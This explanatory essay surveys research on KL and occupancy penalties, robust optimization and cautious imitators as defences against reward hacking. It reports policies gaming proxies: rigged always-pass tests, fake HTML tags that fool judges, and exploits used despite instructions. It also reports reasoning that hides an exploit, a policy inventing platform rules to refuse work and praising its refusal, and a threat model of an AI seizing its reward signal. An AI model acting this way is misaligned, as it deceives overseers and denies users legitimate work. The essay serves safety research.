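$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde z] - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

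The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the gain in proxy reward, which designers can measure. The square root is the most that error could have contributed to that gain. It is zero when the correlation is perfect, and otherwise grows with the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures $\mu$, which describe how often each policy takes each action in each situation.

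The proof is short. A correlation of $r$ means that the proxy can be split as

$$\tilde z = r z + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; e$$

where the error $e$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with $z$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the argument for chi-squared preference optimization, the average of $e$ under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Averaging both sides over the new policy and rearranging gives the theorem.

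Suppose $r = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1 - r^2} = 0.6$, and training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the chi-squared divergence is 4, error accounts for at most 1.2 of that increase, so the true reward has risen by at least $0.3/0.8 \approx 0.38$. If the divergence is 9, error could account for up to 1.8, which is more than the whole increase, so the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem gives designers an objective to maximize, the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller multiple for a better proxy. Designers can't compute $r$ exactly, because it depends on the true reward, and there may be no policy that makes the right side positive.

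### Small changes with large later effects

RLHF usually penalizes changes in the probabilities of actions. For a chatbot that gives a single response, this is equivalent to penalizing changes in occupancy, because nothing follows the response. When actions affect later situations, the two penalties can differ greatly. Suppose the base policy makes an irreversible mistake once in 10,000 steps, and a new policy makes it once in 200. At each step, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.015 nats. But the chance of making the mistake within 500 steps is 92% under the new policy, compared with 5% under the base policy.

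Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like theirs. They expect the difference to matter for language models too, as developers train agents that use tools and act over many turns.

Nobody can calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly in a large environment, so the team trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. For each pair of situation and action, the network's output estimates the log ratio of how often the pair occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs under the base policy. The training algorithm subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this ratio.

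They tested the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes patients whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The RLHF environment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the fifth environment, a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

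| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |
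| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every kind of penalty prevented disaster. In the glucose task, though, penalties on action probabilities left patients no better off than the base policy did, while the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The paper's example is a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty increases at those glucose levels because the base policy rarely produces them.

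The tomato result bears on the third requirement, that a concept should apply to things in the world and not to records of them. The proxy reward depends on how the tomatoes look. The occupancy penalty kept the robot from exploiting this, even though nobody had labelled the sprinkler as a trick, presumably because the base policy rarely stood at the sprinkler.

The occupancy penalty isn't always reliable. A version based only on states, not actions, scored −2.18 on the traffic task, barely better than the base policy. On the pandemic task, every method scored far below a policy trained on the true reward.

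Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tightened the bound. They train the policy against the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy, which amounts to maximizing

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde z] - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde z]^2}$$

The quantity subtracted inside the root is the smallest chi-squared divergence at which any policy could earn that much proxy reward, so only divergence beyond it is penalized. In the example with $r = 0.8$ and a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.41. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. A robust policy therefore has to avoid those situations entirely, which is close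 to how they would be treated under a conservative concept.

Across five environments, policies trained for the worst case had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the occupancy penalty, which is unsurprising given their training objective. Their results also varied less as the correlation changed. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a variant of the method also shows which features the worst-case reward depends on, so people can inspect that reward.

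### KL weights that did not stop reward hacking

Experiments with current language models have mostly kept the ordinary KL penalty and varied its weight. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale updated Gao's design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores, then used these judges' scores as the reward for training three other language models.

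When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every run ended in similar reward hacking.

The training algorithm may explain part of this. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, here eight responses to the same prompt. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a KL weight of 0.1 amounts to a penalty of only 0.01 points per nat on the original reward scale. As nearly all responses approach the top score, the standard deviation shrinks, and so does the effective penalty.

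Policies trained on judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high gold scores, but the outputs showed that the Llama policy did so by exploiting the gold judge. It had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1 in a public creative writing benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The team trained these policies without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show whether one would have helped. It does show that a policy can exploit a synthetic gold standard too, and an experiment that relies on one would then record the exploit as success.

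In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on programming problems with exploitable tests. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway for most of the KL weights tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In one run, an Olmo model learned to use the exploits but later stopped.

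The penalty may also have made the hacking harder to notice. In a follow-up, UK AISI compares two runs that both learned to hack. The model trained without a KL penalty wrote reasoning that matched what it went on to do, while the model trained with the penalty could reason about an honest solution and then submit an exploit. One plausible cause is that the penalty grows with every token that changes, and reasoning contains far more tokens than the exploit does. A model can then hack with the least penalty by leaving its reasoning as it was. Two runs are weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a KL penalty can work against the fifth requirement, that unclear cases should reach a person.

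### Where the penalty did help

The clearest evidence in favour of the KL penalty comes from a paper that wants to replace it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with two different rewards. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on new problems:

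| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the model judge almost destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. The paper describes policies that filled their responses with brackets and made-up HTML tags to fool the judge. Adding a KL penalty prevented the worst of this. With the rule-based reward, which was much harder to exploit, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and did not help the larger one.

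In a separate RLHF experiment on following instructions, a KL penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 44.2% to 52.8%. The team had stopped every run early based on its training win rate, so the penalty seems to have helped beyond the effect of early stopping. This is evidence against generalizing Gao's result.

*Gradient regularization*, the paper's alternative, puts no limit on distance. It maximizes

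$$J(\pi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J(\pi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is now just the average proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its slope with respect to the network's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy makes a large difference to its score. The reasoning is that true quality usually changes gradually. If two nearly identical responses have very different proxy scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. In the experiments, the slope grew steeper as hacking began.

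The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a simple bell-shaped policy, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The method also can't detect an error that is broad and flat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that if a judge accepts everything the policy writes, right or wrong, the slope is zero and so is the correction.

Several other 2026 experiments found a trade-off in using a KL penalty to reduce hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models learned to pass programming tests by defining a test function that always reports success. Raising the KL weight above the standard 0.05 suppressed this, but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. A different KL penalty, which compares outputs with what the initial model would write in its default persona, suppressed the exploit and kept the gains in accuracy. *iADD* (2026) reports a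 similar trade-off for image generators, where a KL penalty made hacking less severe but the results didn't match those of the paper's own method, which has no KL term.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raised the KL coefficient step by step on the Reddit summarization task. The policy stayed closer to the reference, but no setting matched the peak gold score of a method that suppresses only updates where the reward model looks unreliable. The paper attributes this to the KL penalty controlling how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

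According to the gradient regularization paper, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams removed the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stable training. These design choices and the reasons given for them don't show what effect the penalty itself had on reward hacking.

### When the reference model already makes the mistake

A penalty can also preserve an error that training would have removed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate every probability. Their policy, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The automatic checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer.

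The KL optimum can't correct a reward that scores a wrong answer as highly as the right one, because it preserves the reference odds between equally rewarded responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer 44% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 6% of the time. The wrong answer still makes up 12% of the accepted responses, however small the penalty. In the experiment, the wrong answer's starting share of accepted responses was about 13%, which limits accuracy under the ideal KL-penalized policy to about 87%.

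Without a KL penalty, the outcome depended on how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut the share of accepted responses that were wrong to 2.5%. Each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems used the same network weights, each rejection made that answer less likely on every problem. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 undid this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

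When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, nothing pushed that answer down. Its share changed little on average at the learning rate the team would have chosen from the checker's rewards, but rose by 60 percentage points at the next higher rate. A pull back toward the reference model would have been useful in that case. Because the network is tiny and the team planted the errors, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real language models. The point about fixed odds still holds for any model at the KL optimum.

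### Rare exploits and common ones

Much of the disagreement comes down to how rare the exploit is in the reference policy. Consider a problem that the model can't solve, where an exploit earns 1 point and every other response earns 0. If the exploit's reference probability is $p$, it stays below half of the KL-penalized optimum only when

$$\beta > \frac{1}{\ln\left((1 - p)/p\right)}$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. For a one-in-a-million exploit, $\beta$ has to be above 0.072. Now consider another problem, which the model solves honestly once in a hundred attempts. By the same formula, $\beta$ has to be below 0.218 for the honest solution to reach one half. Any value in between blocks the exploit and still allows the improvement. If the exploit is also a one-in-a-hundred response, there is no such value, and a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also stops the learning.

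This explanation fits the results. Invented HTML tags are presumably very rare in ordinary answers to mathematics problems, and a KL penalty helped a lot there. The AISI prompts described the exploits in detail, which probably made them far more likely from the start, and the KL weights were also low. At a weight of 0.02, by the formula, the penalty protects only against exploits rarer than about one in $10^{21}$. None of these studies reports how often the reference model would have produced the exploit, so the explanation remains untested. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* states more generally that the probability of hacking is sure to stay small only if it was small in the reference policy and the KL divergence is also small.

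Whether a penalty appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their penalties with an unpenalized run that had already collapsed, so even a penalty that only acted like early stopping would have looked valuable. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from the initial one and found that the penalty added nothing.

If the exploit is common in the reference model, the remaining option is to repair the reward. In another experiment with the multiplication problems, the checker accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to each. Li, Pandey and Chen removed either the shared answer or the unique ones, which fixed the same number of errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% with the shared answer removed and 90.9% with the unique ones removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The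 checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the designers could not have learned from the training scores which repair they needed.

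## When the reference model only imitates trusted behaviour

The reference model is a learned prediction of how people behave, so it may give some probability to things that nobody would do, including exploits. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an optimizer can use these errors to move far from human behaviour while staying close to the reference model.

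The argument involves three policies. The first, $\pi_{\text{people}}$, is the policy of the people whose behaviour the designers trust. The second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the *imitator*, a model trained to predict what those people do next. Reinforcement learning then produces the third, $\pi$, under a KL limit that keeps it near the imitator. The designers only need to trust the people to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear.

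The danger comes from the optimizer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), two of the same researchers examine and reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

An imitator learns by making people's recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{people}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This divergence is an average over what people do, so it increases very little when the imitator gives a small probability to something people never do.

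Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is $\ln(1/0.995)$, or about 0.005 nats, which looks like excellent imitation. Reinforcement learning could then raise the action's probability to one half, and the divergence from the new policy to the imitator would be about 2 nats. The divergence from the new policy to the people would be infinite, because people never take the action.

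Cohen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{people}})$ can be infinite even if $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{people}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ are both arbitrarily small. Ordinary distances don't behave this way, since two towns that are each a mile from a third are at most two miles apart.

### What a careful predictor can't rule out

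Theorem 1 bears on whether a better imitator would solve the problem, because it is about the best predictor that Cohen and colleagues could define, *Solomonoff induction*. This is an ideal form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It covers every hypothesis that a program could express, and gives a hypothesis whose program is $\ell$ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Simpler hypotheses therefore start with more weight, and the data then raise or lower it.

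Take an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the system being about to send an email to the White House. Every hypothesis about how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns nearly the most proxy reward. The twin is absurd as a theory of people, but no data collected before $E$ can favour the original over it.

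The twin's program is longer than the original's by at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(vP) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The program needs the proxy objective $U$, a test for the event $E$, and a number that tells its search when to stop. That number is the target reward $v$ multiplied by the probability $P$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. Since $v$ can be any value below the maximum, it may be possible to choose one that makes the product simple. The constant $d$ covers a search procedure and a few other lines of code.

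Each twin has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original, so together the twins hold at least that fraction of the imitator's belief. If $\pi^*$ is the reward-seeking policy that they predict, then for every sequence of actions after $E$,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{actions}) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(\text{actions}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

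If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign at least a one-in-a-million chance to people suddenly becoming reward maximizers, and a KL budget of 13.9 nats would be enough for the policy to behave that way permanently. A realistic $\Delta$ would be larger, but it doesn't depend on how long the policy runs after the event or on how well the people behaved before it.

An optimizer with a large enough budget can also wait. Imitation uses none of its budget, so unless the task is urgent, the optimizer can save the whole budget for the first simple event that nobody has seen before. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about a system that could get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal and resisting human interference. They assume that this is possible, that only such unsafe strategies earn near-maximal reward permanently, and that the system is clever enough to find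 them.

The problem remains under a stricter divergence. The inequality holds for every sequence of actions, so $\pi^*$ is also within $\Delta \ln 2$ nats of the imitator when the limit is on the order-2 divergence or the largest ratio. A quantilizer that samples from the same imitator has the same weakness, because the weakness is in the imitator.

More training data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and affects it only because, once the simple events have happened, the next new one takes more code to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including $\ln \ln \ln t$. The proof uses events of the form "step number $T$ has arrived". After 7,382,915 steps, for example, the ten-millionth step is still ahead and is easy to describe, as are the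 billionth and the $10^{100}$th.

The proposition doesn't limit how far ahead the simple event may be, and an event at step $10^{100}$ wouldn't matter in practice. How much the proposition matters therefore depends on how often simple new events happen in ordinary use. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

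In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point, arguing that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that reward generalizes further, since a person might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps toward it themselves. The theorem partly supports this reply, because a rule like "add up the rewards" is equally short in any situation. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of reward-seeking, and for a realistic $\Delta$ that bound may be too low to matter under a small budget.

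### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

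The team gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and designed the network so that it could divide this budget among tokens in any way. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teachers learned to say nothing rather than to be encouraging. Mixtral tended to continue the pattern, so the student said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty replies used so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. These teachers also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the teachers couldn't produce silence reliably or change the spacing, but they used nearly all of their budget to make silence more likely.

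GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations. In each cell, the first figure is the share of comparisons won by the teacher named first:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

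A larger KL budget made the teacher's behaviour worse and simpler. To connect this with Proposition 1, Cohen and colleagues note that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is at most 10 nats from Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned from. This is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations.

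The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer finding and using a simple behaviour that the imitator didn't rule out. But the theorem's policy is simple because it is a short program for maximizing reward, while silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both Mixtral and their training process are too weak to show the full effect. Mixtral also isn't a Bayesian predictor, and its tendency to continue a silence could be an ordinary modelling error or a reasonable guess about a transcript that already contains several empty lines.

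### Total KL and KL per token

The silent teachers used most of their KL budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines in a row, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence.

The average KL per token is therefore a misleading measure of safety. Cohen and colleagues retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the budget per token. If the per-token budget determined their behaviour, the teachers should have behaved more like Mixtral. Instead, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget.

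The same arithmetic applies to a per-token penalty, because the policy is penalised once for the switch but receives the extra reward on every later token. Suppose the switch adds 14 nats of KL divergence and then brings an extra 0.1 points of reward per token. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the extra reward offsets the penalty after 140 tokens, and with a coefficient of 10, after 1,400. Over 100,000 tokens, the switch adds only 0.00014 nats per token to the average, too little for a designer watching that average to notice.

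Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient. The penalty either became too small to matter once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, or was so large that the teacher never learned anything. They recommend that developers track the total KL divergence.

### An imitator that asks for help

An ordinary KL penalty fails the fifth requirement, that unclear cases should reach a person. The policy has to divide all of its probability among the available responses, and asking a person isn't one of them unless somebody adds it. The penalty can even give the policy more freedom where the imitator is less certain what people would do. If the imitator confidently predicts that people would almost never take an action, it might give that action a probability of one in a million, and a policy that always took it would be 13.8 nats away. In an unfamiliar situation, the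 imitator might spread its probability more widely and give the action 1%, which reduces the distance to 4.6 nats.

Cohen and colleagues take their proposed remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about people, but the imitator in that paper gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

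Suppose a hospital system has two equally plausible hypotheses about which dose its doctors would give:

| Dose | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| High | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask a doctor | | | 0% | 20% |

If A is true, no doctor would give the high dose. A policy that always gave it would still be only 2.3 nats from the averaging imitator, but infinitely far from the cautious one. The twins in Theorem 1 don't work against the cautious imitator for the same reason. It needs only one plausible hypothesis under which people carry on as before to give an action a low probability.

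A hypothesis counts as plausible if its current weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses and leads to more questions. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$.

Theorem 4 of the 2024 work then takes only a line. Write $\pi_{\min}$ for the cautious imitator. If the truth is in the plausible set, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one, so for every action $a$,

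$$\pi_{\min}(a) \le \pi_{\text{people}}(a), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\min}(a)} \ge \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{people}}(a)}$$

Averaging over the policy's own actions gives $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\min}) \ge D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{people}})$. Any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people themselves, a guarantee the ordinary imitator couldn't provide. Such a policy can never do anything the people would never do, but it can still do things they would do very rarely, since 10 nats allow it to take a one-in-a-million action 76% of the time.

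Disagreement between the hypotheses now uses up some of the KL budget. The cautious imitator's probabilities for the three doses add up to 80%, so any policy that always chooses a dose itself has a KL divergence from the imitator of at least $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. If the probabilities added up to only 1%, the divergence would be at least 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, and recommend that it ask a person whenever it declines.

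Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves once convinced that the recommendations don't match the right tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about the employee, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps, which should include about 12,300 recommendations, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

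The theory guarantees far less than this. It proves that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so questions become rarer. But if the hypotheses started with equal weights, the proven limit on that sum for the travel agency is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is far too large to restrict how often questions are asked in a run of 32,768 steps. The proofs also require one of the hypotheses to be exactly right, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this will often be unrealistic.

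The remedy resembles Taylor and colleagues' 2016 suggestion, based on KWIK learning, to accept only unambiguously positive instances. Both methods query a person when their hypotheses disagree, but a KWIK learner would query whether something is a burrito, while this imitator queries what a person would do next. The imitator's hypotheses might all predict that a tired cook sometimes serves undercooked chicken, in which case it would not query anyone.

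Cohen and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that they have not tested their remedy. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. They add that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and that needing people to answer questions may be a serious drawback.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

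The idea of taking the lowest estimate came from an earlier reinforcement learning agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent keeps many models of the world. It selects the most likely ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. A mentor, who may be a person, takes over when the agent judges that the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

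The main safety theorem for the pessimistic agent also uses a twin of the true world model that no data can refute. For any event $E$ that has never happened, the twin matches the true model until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include this twin, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. In the 2024 theorem, an untested hypothesis about people lets the optimizer act strangely, whereas here an untested hypothesis about the world keeps the agent from causing $E$, because the agent plans for the worst case instead of averaging over its hypotheses.

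This covers dangers that nobody has described, which was also the aim of the 2016 proposal, if the mentor doesn't cause them and a program of limited complexity could recognize them. The agent can still act differently from its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

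*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case planning with a simpler method, giving the agent a prior that allows for a loss of $-L$ even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability $p$ to a permanent loss, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$, and a mentor takes over whenever that value falls to $-1$ or below. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to make the mentor take over.

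They prove that if $L$ is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles both the required $L$ and the proven limit on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety. They also prove how quickly the agent's performance catches up with its best mentor's, whereas Cohen and Hutter had shown only that it eventually does.

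The new agent isn't computable either, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it won't achieve things that are simple to describe but beyond every mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

### A version that runs on current models

An algorithm similar to the lowest-probability rule already works with ordinary generative models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least $s$ of several models are safe, but that we don't know which. In each round, the algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after $R$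 rounds, it abstains.

With $s = 1$ and a single round, the algorithm outputs each response with probability equal to the lowest that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the cautious imitator's rule, applied to a handful of models instead of the plausible hypotheses. In general, the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

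Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed completely, and the unsafe one gave all its probability to its own picture, which made it easy to detect.

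Separately trained language models may agree far less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between them can shrink exponentially with output length, in which case the algorithm nearly always abstains. The cautious imitator would have the same trouble with long texts. If it had a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, it would finish a 1,000-token answer without help about 0.004% of the time.

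The models in a small ensemble may also all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble could be a step toward their imitator, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

A variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) already shows the pressure to abstain less. If the system has accepted nothing after its last round, it returns one of the rejected candidates with probability one half. Users get more answers, but about half of the cases that the original algorithm would have left for a person no longer reach a person.

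## Typical behaviour and acceptable outcomes

Suppose a reference model predicted trusted people perfectly, and training kept a policy close to it. The policy would then behave much as those people typically do. The 2016 proposal was about which outcomes count as acceptable, so anyone who claims that KL penalties and offline conservatism implement conservative concepts has to connect typical behaviour with acceptable outcomes. The argument needs three premises:

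1. Samples from the reference policy or the dataset serve as positive examples.
2. The method excludes what is unlike them.
3. What is like them is acceptable.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, or a direct rejection of it. Cohen and colleagues instead compare KL regularization with quantilization, and call the two closely related. Parts of the argument have defenders. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, one reader doubts that people will ever give good feedback on questions as hard as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, the reader argues, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback.

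### Who approved the examples?

Somebody had labelled Yudkowsky's five burritos as good, but nobody has done this for the records in an offline dataset or for the text that language models learn from. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* points out that this text contains falsehoods, offensive language, private information and buggy code, and a model trained to predict it learns to produce these too.

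The best reply is that developers select the examples later, through supervised fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations. Selection can also start during pretraining. In conditional training, which worked best in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the model learns to predict text given a score for how much people would like it, so users can later ask for high-scoring text. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* lists proposals from 2023 onwards for choosing or synthesizing pretraining data with alignment in mind.

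This reply only partly repairs the premise. Labellers approve thousands of demonstrations, but the fine-tuned model answers prompts that none of them saw. Its samples are predictions of what approved text would look like, and nobody has approved the samples themselves. In conditional training, the scores can come from a model of human preferences, and errors in such models were the reason for wanting a conservative method.

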